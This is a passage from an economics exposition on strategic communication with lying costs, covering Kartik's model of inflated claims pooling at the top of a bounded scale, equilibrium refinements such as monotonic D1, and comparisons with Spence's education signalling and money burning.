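A fixed cost F below b² rules out full revelation. Suppose an equilibrium were fully revealing, and take any state t for which t + b is still on the scale. A sender who tells the truth in state t has a loss of b². If he instead sent the message that belongs to state t + b, he would get his favourite action and incur a cost of at most F, which is less than b². A sender who is already lying incurs F anyway, so he would switch too. Because the cost does not depend on the size of the lie, a sender who has decided to lie is back in the cheap-talk game.

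A cost can also combine a kink with a curve, for example rv + kv². Honesty then requires the slope of the kink, r, to be at least 2b. If r is smaller, the sender lies by the v that solves r + 2kv = 2b. With r = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0.1, the lie is 0.05, half its size without the kink. The table compares these cases.

| Cost of overstating by v | Truth-telling if | Otherwise, with states from 0 upward |
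|---|---|---|
| kv² | never | full revelation; the lie approaches b/k |
| rv | r ≥ 2b | full revelation with m = 2bt/r; the lie grows without limit |
| rv + kv² | r ≥ 2b | full revelation; the lie approaches (2b − r)/(2k) |
| F for any lie | F ≥ b² | no full revelation |

A kink elsewhere on the curve can instead make the sender lie by the same amount in many states, though the receiver still learns every state. Suppose an auditor charges 0.1 per unit for misstatements up to 0.5 and 0.3 per unit for anything beyond that. In low states the sender doubles the truth. From state 0.5 upward he overstates by 0.5, where the higher rate begins, because his gain of 0.2 per unit is more than the rate on smaller lies and less than the rate on larger ones.

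### How much convexity is needed?

For a general cost c(v) that depends only on the size of the lie, the condition from the previous section reads

c′(v)(1 + v′) = 2b,

where v′ is the rate at which the lie grows with the state. If the lie is constant, v′ is zero and c′(v) = 2b. With a convex cost, a lie smaller than this has a marginal cost below 2b, so v′ is positive and the lie grows. A larger one shrinks. Convexity therefore draws the lie towards this value from either side. For the quadratic cost the value is b/k. For v⁴, which is much flatter near the truth and much steeper far from it, it is about 0.37.

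Whether the constant lie is an equilibrium is a separate question. Call the constant v* and let the sender pose as a state x above his own. His loss is

(x − b)² + c(v* + x).

For this to be smallest at x = 0, its slope there must be zero, which again gives c′(v*) = 2b, and it must curve upward there, which requires c″(v*) > −2. So c″(v*) may be negative. Where the lie still varies with the state, c″ must stay above −2 divided by the slope of the message rule. If c″ is above −2 for every size of lie, the sender does not gain from distant jumps either.

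The 2 comes from the sender's payoff from the action. A sender who poses as a much higher state gets an action that is too high even for him, so this lie would be unattractive without any lying cost. Strict convexity is therefore sufficient for full revelation in the running example but not necessary. If the sender's payoff instead rises linearly in the action, as in the model of Bertomeu and Cheynel, it has no curvature, so c″ cannot be negative at the equilibrium lie.

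The concave cost c(v) = 0.2√v can make the sender reveal everything when the state can be any number. The marginal cost is 0.2 at v = 0.25, and c″ is −0.4 there. A sender who overstates by 0.25 in every state has a total loss of 0.11, of which 0.10 is lying cost. If he lies enough to get his favourite action, his loss is about 0.118. If he tells the truth, the receiver takes the state to be 0.25 lower than it is, and the sender's loss is 0.1225. So he keeps overstating by 0.25, and the receiver learns the state.

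But 0.2 is also well above the 0.034 that a square-root cost needs to make honesty an equilibrium. The same cost function therefore supports one equilibrium in which everybody tells the truth and another in which everybody overstates by 0.25, and the sender's loss is eleven times as large in the second. With a concave cost, the outcome depends heavily on what the receiver expects. A smooth convex cost rules out the honest equilibrium, so a change of convention cannot stop the sender from overstating.

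### Penalties with a ceiling

Many real penalties have a maximum. A court cannot fine a bankrupt firm more than it owns, and an employer can dismiss a dishonest employee only once. Suppose the cost of lying cannot exceed L. How much this limit matters depends on what the sender wants.

In any fully revealing equilibrium, a sender with a fixed bias b could pose as the state b above his own, get his favourite action and gain b². To deter him, the extra lying cost must be at least b², so the ceiling L on the lying cost must be at least b² plus whatever lying cost he already bears. When b = 0.1, a ceiling of 0.01 is enough if he tells the truth. With the quadratic cost and k = 1, he already bears up to 0.01, so the ceiling must be at least 0.02. With k = 0.1, he overstates by up to 1 and bears up to 0.1, so the ceiling must be at least 0.11. A smaller k therefore requires a higher ceiling, because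 the sender bears a larger lying cost in equilibrium.

Now suppose the sender always wants the receiver to think the state is higher, and gains 0.2 for every unit by which the action rises, however high it already is. If the ceiling is 0.02, the sender in state 0.4 gains by posing as state 1, because this raises his payoff before lying costs by 0.12 and his lying cost by only about 0.01. Comparing neighbouring states would not reveal this problem, because near the truth the incentive and the equation for the message rule are the same as in the running example.

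No choice of messages can fix this. In any fully revealing equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 1, the sender in state 0 could send the message he uses in state 1. He would gain 0.2, and his lying cost would rise by at most the ceiling, L. The ceiling must therefore be at least 0.2, twenty times what an honest sender with a bias of 0.1 requires. On a scale from 0 to 10, it must be at least 2. If the state has no upper limit, no finite ceiling is high enough, because the sender can always gain more than the largest possible penalty by telling a large enough lie.

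A capped penalty is therefore dangerous with such senders, because it can deter every small exaggeration and still leave enormous ones profitable. Making the penalty rise faster does not help, because an enormous lie already incurs the maximum penalty.

A sender with limited bias can also reach a ceiling on the cost if the cost levels off gradually and the marginal cost never reaches 2b. For example, c(v) = 0.08(1 − e^(−2v)) has a marginal cost that starts at 0.16, and the cost levels off at 0.08. The equation for a general cost implies that the sender's lying cost rises from state to state at the rate 2b − c′(v). As the lies grow, c′(v) shrinks and this rate approaches 2b = 0.2, but the cost cannot exceed 0.08. It reaches that limit, and the message becomes infinite, at a state of about 0.8. Higher states have no messages left to distinguish them. Kartik and colleagues require the marginal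 cost to be bounded away from zero, which rules out this failure.

Bounded penalties can prevent full revelation by making low states pool, according to Caskey (2026), *Bounded Misreporting Costs*, which Bertomeu cites. In Bertomeu's summary, the equilibrium can use only two messages if every state is possible. It makes sense that the low states pool. Once the penalty reaches its ceiling, a given high message costs the same in every state far enough below it, so the cost cannot separate those states. The outcome resembles the "low" and "high" of the cheap-talk game with b = 0.1, although the small number of messages there came from the size of the bias and not from a limit on punishment.

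Bertomeu's model avoids the problem by assumption. He requires the reporting cost to be strictly convex and to grow without bound as the report moves away from the sender's reference point, which is a private benchmark and not necessarily the true state. His states lie in a bounded interval, so the sender's gain from moving the receiver's action is also bounded. The proof that reports stay within a fixed distance of the benchmark only requires the cost to exceed twice the largest payoff, in absolute value, that the action can give the sender. A bounded cost with a high enough ceiling would therefore be enough for that step.

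A quadratic lying cost has no ceiling, and the sender in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model may incur a very large one. He gains one unit of payoff for each unit by which the receiver's estimate rises, and his lying cost is half the cost intensity k times the square of the lie. Without the model's noise and separate cost of deception, he overstates by 1/k at a cost of 1/(2k), which is 0.5 at k = 1 and 50 at k = 0.01. For any ceiling on the cost, the equilibrium requires more than the ceiling allows if k is low enough. Bertomeu and Cheynel find in their full model that communication approaches full revelation as k shrinks towards zero, while the sender's bias and costs grow without limit. They add that such a sender would probably refuse to communicate if he could. A right to stay silent therefore limits the cost he will bear, much as a legal maximum does.

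## What happens when the scale of messages has a top?

The fully revealing equilibrium requires claims above the highest state, which many real scales don't allow. A teacher cannot give more than the top grade, and an employee rating himself from one to five cannot write six. Kartik studied a sender whose states and claims both lie between 0 and 1. He proved that no equilibrium in which claims rise with the state reveals every state, however large the cost intensity k.

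### Why the claims run out

A ceiling does not change the message rule below it. The equation for the rule compares each state only with its neighbours, so a sender in state 0.36 still says "0.46". But the curve reaches the claim "1" before the state reaches 1, and no claims are left for the states above that point. Putting a message of 1 into the solution for the curve gives the highest state that could separate:

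t̄ = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)).

This is about 0.90 when b = 0.1 and k = 1. It is below 1 for every positive b and k because the sender must exaggerate.

Starting the curve from a higher claim in state 0 makes it reach the ceiling sooner, because two solutions of the equation never cross. The curve also cannot bend back to meet the truth at state 1, because it steepens near the truth, as it does on an unlimited scale. Kartik's proof for general payoffs uses the same two facts.

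*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) rules out full revelation in which the sender in the highest state stands out by claiming too little. Suppose the receiver learns every state. The sender in state 1 must understate, because if he told the truth, a sender just below could copy him for almost no lying cost and get a higher action. If senders in some lower states overstate, then the claim must drop sharply from above the truth to below it as the state rises. But low claims suit low states better than high ones, so if the sender just above the drop is willing to make the low claim, the sender just below it would switch to it. The remaining possibility is that the sender understates in every state. Then claims rise with the state near 0, and a sender who copies a slightly higher state gets a higher action while moving closer to the truth.

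When the truth is the message with the lowest cost in every state, as in the running example, the result also holds for equilibria in which claims do not rise with the state or the sender randomises.

This result depends on the top of the scale being the claim with the lowest lying cost in the highest state. Kartik notes in a footnote that full revelation may return if the lowest-cost claim is below the top and k is large enough. The modest profession from the previous section is an example. Its cost was (m − t + 0.3)², so the lowest-cost claim in state 1 is 0.7. With k = 1 and b = 0.1, the sender in state 1 says "0.8", which the scale allows, and the receiver learns the state in every case. As k falls, the claims rise. At k = 1/3 the bias and the modesty cancel, and the sender says the literal truth in every state. Below 1/3 the highest states would need claims above 1, so full revelation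 fails again.

### Low states separate, high states pool

Instead of full revelation, Kartik finds equilibria in which the sender follows the same curve as before up to some cutoff state and claims "1" in every state above it.

The cutoff is not 0.90, the last state that could separate. A sender in that state would claim "1" anyway, so joining the states above him would cost nothing extra and would raise the action from 0.90 to 0.95. He would join, and so would senders a little below him. The pool therefore grows downward until the jump to "1" costs as much as it gains. With a single pool, a sender at the cutoff t is indifferent when

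b² − ((1−t)/2 − b)² = k[(1−t)² − (ρ(t)−t)²].

The left side is how much more the sender gains from the pool's action, (1+t)/2, than from the action t. The right side is the extra lying cost of claiming "1" instead of ρ(t).

With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the solution is t = 0.862. If the sender in that state separates, he says "0.962", gets the action 0.862, and loses 0.01 from the action and 0.01 from lying. If he says "1", the receiver takes the action 0.931, the midpoint of the pool. This is 0.031 below the sender's favourite action, so his loss from the action falls to 0.001, but his lying cost rises to 0.019. He loses 0.02 in total either way.

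| State | Claim | Receiver's action | Sender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.020 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.018 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.029 |

No sender makes a claim between 0.962 and 1. The sender in state 1 tells the truth, but the receiver underestimates his state by 0.069. He would claim more to set himself apart, but 1 is the top of the scale. Most senders in the pool lose less than the 0.02 they would lose if the receiver learned the state, because the receiver takes them for the average of the pool. Only those in states above about 0.97 lose more.

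The receiver errs only in the pool, which is 0.138 long, so his expected loss is 0.138³/12, or about 0.0002. Under cheap talk it was 0.031, about 140 times as much. It would be 0.01 if he let the sender choose the action, an alternative that Kartik also considers.

The pool also does not grow with the scale. If states and claims both ran from 0 to 10, with k = 1, only states within 0.138 of the top would pool, because the sender's lie gets close to 0.1 well below that point. The pool is therefore a smaller share of the states on a longer scale. This fits the result of Kartik and colleagues that the receiver can learn every state when the scale has no top.

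### Several groups under one claim

The states that pool at the top can split into several intervals. Kartik's model gives each claim an unlimited number of wordings. All wordings of "1" have the same lying cost for a sender in a given state, so the players are back in the cheap-talk game among the states that claim "1". The receiver can tell the intervals apart by the wording, and with equally likely states and quadratic payoffs, each interval must again be 4b longer than the one below.

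At b = 0.1 and k = 1, a second interval is impossible. It would have to be more than 0.4 long, so the cutoff would lie below 0.6. A sender at the cutoff would gain at most b² = 0.01 from a better action, but its lying cost would rise by at least 0.15.

Weaker lying costs do make room. At k = 0.1 the curve reaches the ceiling at state 0.37, so at least 63 per cent of the states must pool. A single pool of that length would lead the receiver to an action more than 0.3 above the cutoff, when the sender there wants one only 0.1 above it. He would rather be recognised, so a single pool cannot attract him. The equilibrium has two groups:

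- States below 0.324 separate, with claims up to 0.93.
- States from 0.324 to 0.462 claim "1" in one wording, and the receiver chooses 0.393.
- States from 0.462 to 1 claim "1" in another wording, and the receiver chooses 0.731.

A sender at 0.462 wants 0.562, which is equally far from 0.393 and 0.731. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.013, less than half the loss under cheap talk.

In this example, a single pool is possible if and only if t̄ is at least 1 − 4b. This always holds if k or b is at least 1/4. At b = 0.1, it holds for k down to about 0.22, and below that every equilibrium of this kind needs two or more groups. If the sender could send only a number, without a remark, such equilibria would not exist at those lower values of k.

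In an example from Kartik's 2004 paper, managers ask employees to rate their own skills so that the firm can plan its training. The employees cluster around the highest ratings because a low one could later count against them when the firm decides on bonuses or layoffs. An employee may give himself top marks for using the firm's software and then tell the manager that he could use some training in it. Someone who saw only the forms would conclude that the manager had learned nothing. The explanation is plausible, but it is an illustration that Kartik did not test against data.

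Kartik's Theorem 2 shows that an equilibrium with this structure exists for every positive k, under his general payoffs. The proof moves a candidate cutoff down from t̄ and builds the intervals above it in order, using the indifference condition of each interval to construct the next. The end of the last interval moves continuously with the cutoff, and the proof shows that it equals 1 for some cutoff. If no positive cutoff works, an equilibrium exists in which no state separates and every sender claims "1".

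### Beliefs about claims that nobody makes

These equilibria depend on how the receiver would interpret an unexpected claim, such as "0.98" in the running example. If he inferred state 0.95 from it, senders near the cutoff would use it and the equilibrium would break down. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not restrict such beliefs, so it also allows many other equilibria, and Kartik needs a reason to focus on the ones above.

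He takes it from the D1 criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. When an unexpected message arrives, D1 compares states by which responses from the receiver would make the sender glad to have sent it. If the sender in one state would gain under a strictly wider set of responses than the sender in another, the receiver should not attribute the message to the second state. Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov strengthened the criterion in a 2003 paper on bequests. Their version, monotonic D1, requires that claims rise with the state and that a higher claim never lead to a lower action. It then applies the test only to responses that respect this order.

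For the claim "0.98", the allowed responses lie between 0.862, the action after "0.962", and 0.931, the action after "1". Three senders compare as follows:

| State | Lowest action that would tempt him to say "0.98" |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.894 |
| 0.862 (the cutoff) | 0.884 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 |

The sender is more easily tempted to say "0.98" at the cutoff than in any other state, so the receiver must attribute that message to state 0.862 and act accordingly. Since 0.862 is below 0.884, the sender does not want to say "0.98" at the cutoff or in any other state.

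The same reasoning excludes pooling on any claim below the top. Suppose the sender claimed "0.7" throughout a range of states. The claims just above 0.7 would then go unused, because if they separated the states just above the pool, the sender in the pool's highest state could use one of them at a negligible extra lying cost and induce a clearly higher action. Under monotonic D1, the receiver attributes these unused claims to the highest state in the pool. The sender in that state, or in one just below it, could then claim "0.71" and be taken for the highest in the pool instead of the average. Only pooling on "1" avoids this problem, because no higher claim exists. Kartik proves that every equilibrium that passes the test has the structure described above, except perhaps for what the sender does at the single cutoff state, and that at least one equilibrium with that structure always passes.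 Cho and Joel Sobel had found pooling at the top by similar means in ordinary signalling games with a capped signal.

The original D1 criterion is too weak here, as Kartik's 2004 paper shows with an example. With b = 0.1 and a very small k, there is an equilibrium in which the sender says "0.4" in every state and the receiver responds with 0.5. The message conveys nothing, yet the equilibrium passes D1. Any claim above 0.4 is closer to the truth for the sender in state 1, so to keep him from making it, the receiver has to answer it with an action below 0.5. Monotonic D1 directly rules out this pattern, in which a higher claim brings a lower action.

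The case for these equilibria therefore depends on the assumption that a receiver never responds to a higher claim with a lower action. This assumption is natural in a game where senders in higher states prefer higher claims, but it does not follow from rationality alone. Without it, other equilibria remain possible.

### Strong lying costs

The table shows how the equilibrium changes with the cost intensity when b = 0.1.

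| Cost intensity k | Highest state that could separate | Cutoff | Groups claiming "1" | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.324 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 2 | 0.030 |
| 0.005 | 0.025 | 0 | 2 | 0.031 |

As k grows, every equilibrium approaches truth-telling, including those that monotonic D1 excludes. The receiver never chooses an action outside the range from 0 to 1, so the sender can gain only a limited amount by lying. In the running example, his loss from the action is at most 1.1² = 1.21, when the state is 1 and the receiver chooses 0. He therefore never tells a lie that costs more than this, so no lie is larger than 1.1/√k. This bound is loose, since at k = 10 it allows lies of 0.35, while no lie in the table's equilibrium exceeds 0.016.

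For large k, the pool is about 1.6 times b/k long. The receiver's loss depends on the cube of that length, so multiplying k by ten reduces the loss almost a thousandfold. Some states pool however large k is, but the receiver's loss quickly becomes negligible as k grows.

Lying costs can also make communication possible where cheap talk conveys nothing, as when b = 0.5. Kartik's Proposition 3 implies that with equally likely states and quadratic payoffs, the sender reveals something once k exceeds b − 1/4, or 0.25 here. At k = 1, the states below about 0.39 separate and the rest pool, and the receiver's loss falls from 0.083 to about 0.019. For biases of at least 1/4, all the equilibria with this structure have a single pool and the same cutoff. Once the cutoff is above zero, it rises with k, so at a higher k the receiver learns everything he learned before and more.

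### Vanishing lying costs

As k shrinks, the curve becomes so steep that it reaches the ceiling almost at once, and nearly every sender claims "1". The receiver then learns almost nothing from the claim itself and relies on its wording, which sorts the states into intervals like those of cheap talk. In the running example, no state separates once k is 0.0075 or less. Senders in states below 0.3 then claim "1" in one wording and those in states above 0.3 use another, and the receiver acts exactly as in the two-interval equilibrium of cheap talk.

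But shrinking the lying cost toward zero does not recover every cheap-talk equilibrium. When k = 0, babbling is an equilibrium at b = 0.1. For any positive k, however small, no equilibrium that passes monotonic D1 comes close to it. If every sender claimed "1" and the receiver learned nothing, the sender in state 0 could say "0" instead, and the receiver would have to attribute this claim to state 0. The sender prefers that to babbling, and he would also avoid his lying cost.

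With free messages he could not do this, because senders in other states could say "0" just as easily. A tiny lying cost does little to stop them, but it changes how the receiver interprets the claim, because the sender in state 0 now has the most to gain from making it.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, call this requirement "no incentive to separate", meaning that in the cheap-talk game the sender in the lowest state must not want the receiver to know the state. They prove that as lying costs shrink to zero, any limit of equilibria in which both claims and actions are monotonic meets the requirement.

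In the running example, this condition limits the length of the first interval. If that interval has length ℓ, the sender in state 0 gets the action ℓ/2, which he prefers to 0 as long as ℓ/2 is at most 2b. So ℓ can be at most 4b. The N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N−1) = 1. If ℓ is more than 4b, then 2bN(N+1) is less than 1, which is exactly the condition for N + 1 intervals to fit. So the sender in state 0 wants to separate whenever there is room for one more interval, and only the equilibrium with the most intervals survives.

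Chen and colleagues prove in general that at least one equilibrium passes the test, because whenever one fails, another exists with one more interval. Under the further assumption that Crawford and Sobel used to rank equilibria, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

They also reach the same requirement without lying costs. In one version, some senders are always honest and some receivers always believe what they hear, and the shares of both groups shrink to zero. In another, the sender can prove that his state is no higher than it really is. Although he usually wants to seem higher, this lets the sender in state 0 prove his state and leave any equilibrium that violates the requirement. If the sender could instead prove that his state is no lower than it is, the result would be full revelation, because the sender in state 1 would prove his state first, then the sender just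 below him, and so on down.

Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether the requirement still holds in the limit if the players' strategies are not monotonic. The selection result still gives economists a reason to focus on the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, and this reason does not depend on the players agreeing on what is best for both.

Kartik also lets the sender stay silent at no cost, in the case where the sender always wants the receiver to think the state is as high as possible. This does not restore full revelation. In the equilibria he constructs, the receiver takes silence to mean state 0, so no sender above state 0 gains from it and the pool at the top remains. With silence allowed, the model's two limits match the two traditions Kartik set out to connect. As k grows without bound, the receiver learns every state through honest claims, as in the models of Grossman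 and Milgrom, where lying is impossible. When k is close to zero, every sender claims "1" and the receiver learns nothing, as in cheap talk with a large bias.

### How much room would restore full revelation?

The receiver can learn every state, even when the states are bounded, if the sender can claim numbers far enough above the highest one. In Kartik's 2004 paper, claims run from 0 to a limit P, while the states end at 1. For each P there is a smallest cost intensity at which a fully revealing equilibrium exists. This threshold is infinite at P = 1, falls as P rises, and reaches zero only if claims have no limit.

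For the running example one can calculate the threshold from the message rule, because the limit must be at least as high as the claim that the sender makes in state 1. That claim solves

ρ − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kρ/b)) = 1.

At k = 1 it is about 1.1, and at k = 0.01 it is about 4.8. Turning the calculation round gives the weakest lying cost that works for each limit:

| Highest permitted claim P | Smallest k for full revelation (b = 0.1) |
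|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 1.01 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 4.8 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

When the lying cost is substantial, a slightly longer scale is therefore enough for full revelation. At k = 1, extending the scale by a tenth eliminates a pool of 14 per cent of the states, so the sender reveals everything. At k = 0.01, full revelation requires a scale almost five times as long as the range of states.

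At k = 0.01, the sender in state 1 claims 4.8, a lie of 3.8. The lie approaches b/k = 10 only far up an unlimited scale. When k is very small, the claim in state 1 is close to √(2b/k), so dividing k by 100 makes the required scale roughly ten times as long.

The designer of a rating form can therefore reduce pooling at the top without raising the penalty for exaggeration, by adding grades above any that an employee could deserve. This works only if readers treat the extra grades as inflated claims about a fixed range of ability. If they come to see the new top grade as the literal description of the best employee, that employee's honest grade is again the highest one available, and pooling returns because there is no higher grade to claim.

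## How does this compare with full revelation in signalling models?

Economists had a theory of full revelation through costly behaviour before they had one of cheap talk. In 1973 Michael Spence asked whether able workers could show employers their ability by staying in school, even if school taught them nothing. His model has no messages or lies, but it leads to an equation much like the one for inflated messages.

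### Education as a signal

Suppose a worker's ability t is the value of what he produces. Employers cannot see it, but they compete for workers, so the wage equals the ability they infer. Education of amount z costs the worker z/t. In his survey *Silver Signals*, Riley (2001) writes the worker's payoff as the wage minus a cost of education. The single-crossing condition then requires only that extra education cost an abler worker less, as it does here.

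Suppose first that there are two workers, with abilities 1 and 2. If employers can tell them apart, they earn 1 and 2, and the weaker one takes no education. A unit of education costs the weaker worker 1 and the abler worker 1/2. The abler worker must take at least 1 unit, or the weaker one would gain by copying him, and would take up to 2 units to avoid a wage of 1. Any amount from 1 to 2 therefore reveals both abilities, provided that employers take anything less as a sign of low ability. Spence accepted the whole range as equilibria, a conclusion that Riley calls controversial.

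Now let ability take any value from 1 to 2, and let z(t) be the education that a worker of ability t takes. If he copies a worker of ability s, his payoff is s − z(s)/t. For s = t to be his best choice, we need z′(t)/t = 1. With no education at the bottom, the solution is

z(t) = (t² − 1)/2.

A worker of ability 1.5 takes 0.625 units of education and the ablest takes 1.5. Copying a distant ability does not help a worker either, because the payoff from copying ability s changes with s at the rate 1 − s/t, which is positive when s is below the true ability t and negative when it is above. The ablest worker needed only 1 unit when the only other ability was 1, but now he also has to distinguish himself from a worker of ability 1.99, for whom each unit of education costs almost the same.

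The lying-cost equation has the same structure. In both models, the slope of the rule times the marginal cost of the signal equals the marginal gain from being thought higher:

- Education: z′(t) × 1/t = 1
- Lying cost: ρ′(t) × 2k(ρ(t) − t) = 2b

The education curve starts with a slope of 1 and the message curve with an infinite slope, but only because the education example has a linear cost. If education cost z²/(2t), its marginal cost would also start at zero, and the solution, z = √(t² − 1), would also start with an infinite slope.

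### The least-cost outcome

Adding a constant to z(t) gives another solution to the equation. Suppose every worker took 0.3 more education. The worker of ability 1 would then pay for education and earn a wage of 1, but he could earn 1 without any education, because employers cannot infer an ability below the lowest. *Incentive Compatibility and Differentiability* (Mailath and von Thadden, 2010) gives the general form of this argument. If every type gains from being thought higher, the lowest type already faces the worst possible inference, so no threat can keep him from choosing the signal he likes best.

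In Spence's model with a continuum of abilities, the least-cost, or Riley, outcome is the only fully revealing equilibrium. With only two workers, a range of such equilibria exists because there are levels of education that nobody chooses, but a continuum leaves no unchosen levels between one ability and the next.

The argument does not carry over to lying costs, because a receiver who answers "0" with an action above 0.2 can still deter that message. Kartik and colleagues could not derive the least-cost outcome from the equilibrium concept alone for this reason, so they adopted it as the usual convention. Eso and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, give a better reason for choosing it. They ask which equilibria survive when the sender can make deviations that the receiver finds credible. Only the Riley outcome survives in standard signalling games, and only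 a similar, fully revealing equilibrium survives in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with costly signals.

Riley singled out this outcome in a different setting, where employers move first and offer combinations of education and wage. There it can fail to be an equilibrium. In the example with two workers, the more able one ends up with 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. If more than half of all workers are able, the average ability exceeds 1.5, and an employer can attract everyone at a profit by offering a wage just above 1.5 with no education. In 1979 Riley responded to this problem by counting an outcome as an equilibrium if no new offer would be profitable once rivals could respond with offers of their own.

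When the informed party moves first, the fully revealing equilibrium does not depend on the proportions of the different types, as is also true with lying costs. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, find this the least appealing feature of the result. If one used car in a hundred is bad, the owners of the other ninety-nine still have to offer long warranties to set themselves apart, whereas if no car were bad they would offer none. The running example has the same discontinuity. If states below 0.5 have a probability of one in a million, the sender in state 0.5 still overstates by almost 0.1, but if those states were impossible he would tell the truth. Kreps and Sobel think pooling is more reasonable in such cases. Their objection applies equally to lying costs, and the theorem of Kartik and colleagues does not resolve it.

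### Mailath's conditions

Both equations assume that the signal varies smoothly with the state, so they would not describe a rule that reveals every state but jumps. Mailath (1987) showed in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types* that, for a large class of games, a rule must be differentiable if it reveals every state and no sender wants to copy another. The result also requires that either the lowest type sends the signal he would send to an informed receiver or a version of single crossing holds.

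Kartik and colleagues built their proof on his, but their sender violates some of his assumptions. The table compares the two.

| Mailath's assumption | What Kartik and colleagues do with it |
|---|---|
| The sender has a single best signal if the receiver knows the state | Keep it; with lying costs this signal is the truth |
| Where the cost of the signal does not bend upward, its marginal cost stays above some positive number | Keep it |
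| A higher signal is relatively more attractive in a higher state | Keep it |
| The sender gains from being thought higher, whatever the receiver now believes | Weaken it; he need gain only when the receiver's belief is correct |
| The marginal cost of the signal, divided by the marginal gain from a higher belief, moves in one direction as the state rises | Replace it; the marginal gain from a higher belief must rise with the state |
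| The states have a lowest and a highest value | Replace it; there is no highest state |

The fourth and fifth changes are necessary because the running example's sender does not always want the receiver to believe the state is higher. In state 0.14, he gains from raising the receiver's belief up to 0.24 and loses from raising it further. At 0.24 his marginal gain is zero, so the ratio in the fifth row is undefined.

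Kartik and colleagues considered only smooth rules. For the running example with states from 0 upward, a later theorem by Mailath and von Thadden also covers rules that are not smooth. It allows unbounded states and requires the sender to gain from a higher belief only at the point where the receiver's belief is correct. The quadratic payoffs also meet its other conditions. So if the sender in state 0 tells the truth, a fully revealing rule cannot jump, and the inflated curve is the only fully revealing rule.

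The same paper extends the result to signals with a linear cost and an upper limit. Mailath's original theorem excluded these signals, including the example in which education costs z/t. The paper also corrects Mailath on single crossing. If single crossing holds for every pair of states along the curve, no sender wants to copy another. The converse holds only for neighbouring states, so a fully revealing equilibrium can exist even if the condition fails for distant ones.

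### What education does not have

A worker of ability 1 wants employers to think his ability is 2, and would like 3 even better. The sender in the running example wants the receiver to overestimate the state by only 0.1, and would rather the receiver knew the true state than overestimated it by more than 0.2. He is therefore less tempted than a worker to imitate someone in a much higher state, which is also why a modest ceiling on the penalty was enough to deter him. This difference disappears if the bias is large. Kartik calls the bias large when the sender in the lowest state wants an action at least as high as the one that suits the highest state, which here means b ≥ 1, and he points out that signalling models usually make this assumption.

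The models also differ in what the sender would do if the receiver were already informed. A worker whose ability employers could see would take no education, however able he was, so to reveal greater ability he must move further from the amount he would otherwise choose. With lying costs, a sender facing an informed receiver would tell the truth. The truthful message rises with the state, so the gap between it and the message he sends can settle at b/k.

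This second contrast depends on Spence's assumption that nobody likes studying. Suppose instead that a worker of ability t would take t units of schooling for their own sake, and that taking z units costs (z − t)². The equation becomes z′(t) × 2(z(t) − t) = 1. This is the lying-cost equation with a different constant, so overeducation is mathematically equivalent to exaggeration in the lying-cost model. Able workers overeducate themselves by nearly 0.5.

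The two kinds of model differ in whether the signal has a literal meaning. Kartik calls a message inflated if it is higher than the one the sender would send to an informed receiver, and by that definition education could be inflated too. But two years of college do not assert anything about ability. An employer who knew nothing about how workers behave could not estimate ability from education, whereas a receiver who knew nothing about how senders behave could still take "0.46" to mean 0.46, and would be wrong by 0.1.

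### A ceiling on education

Kartik's pool at the top of the scale has a precedent in Cho and Sobel (1990), *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*. They studied senders who always want to seem higher and whose signals have a maximum. Applying the D1 criterion to beliefs about unsent signals, they found that types can pool only on the maximum, for the same reason as in Kartik's model. The lower types reveal themselves with the least costly signals that separate them.

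In the education example, suppose that all abilities from 1 to 2 are equally likely and that education is capped at 1 unit. The curve z(t) reaches 1 at an ability of about 1.73, but every worker of ability 1.5 or more takes the maximum. A worker of ability 1.5 is indifferent between revealing himself and joining this pool. If he reveals himself, he takes 0.625 units, earns 1.5 and has 1.083 left after the cost of education. If he takes the maximum, employers pay him the pool's average ability, 1.75, and his education costs him 0.667, which also leaves 1.083. Nobody takes an amount between 0.625 and 1. For a maximum c between 0.5 and 1.5, the pool starts at an ability of c + 0.5. If the maximum is 0.5 or less, everyone takes it, and if it is 1.5 or more, no pool forms.

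Cho and Sobel prove full revelation if sufficiently costly signals exist. Roughly, the second-highest type must prefer being taken for the lowest type to sending the maximum signal and being taken for the highest. In the example, that would require a maximum signal above 2, so their condition is stricter than necessary for full revelation.

Raising the cost of the signal can make a limit on education irrelevant, but it can't do the same for a scale of literal claims that ends at the highest state. If each unit of education cost twice as much, workers would take half as much, and the ablest would need only 0.75, which is below the limit of 1. In Kartik's model, making lies more costly shrinks the pool but never eliminates it, because the cheapest message for a sender in state 1 is "1", which is already the top of the scale. For a worker of ability 2, the cheapest amount of education is zero,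 which leaves room above it.

The models also differ in whether the pool at the maximum can be divided into smaller groups. In Cho and Sobel's model it can't, because if workers at the maximum could add a remark that sorted them into a better-paid and a worse-paid group, all of them would make the better-paid remark. In Kartik's model a sender with a limited bias may prefer the lower of two actions, so several groups can make the claim "1" and distinguish themselves by how they word it.

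### Burning money

The sender can also reveal the state by destroying money in front of the receiver. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added this option to Crawford and Sobel's game in 2000, letting the sender burn as much money as he likes in addition to sending a free message. Burning a dollar costs the same in every state, so the signal itself lacks the single-crossing property that lying costs and education have.

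Let B(t) be the amount that the sender burns in state t. Its marginal cost is 1, so the condition used above becomes B′(t) = 2b, and if the sender burns nothing in state 0,

B(t) = 2bt.

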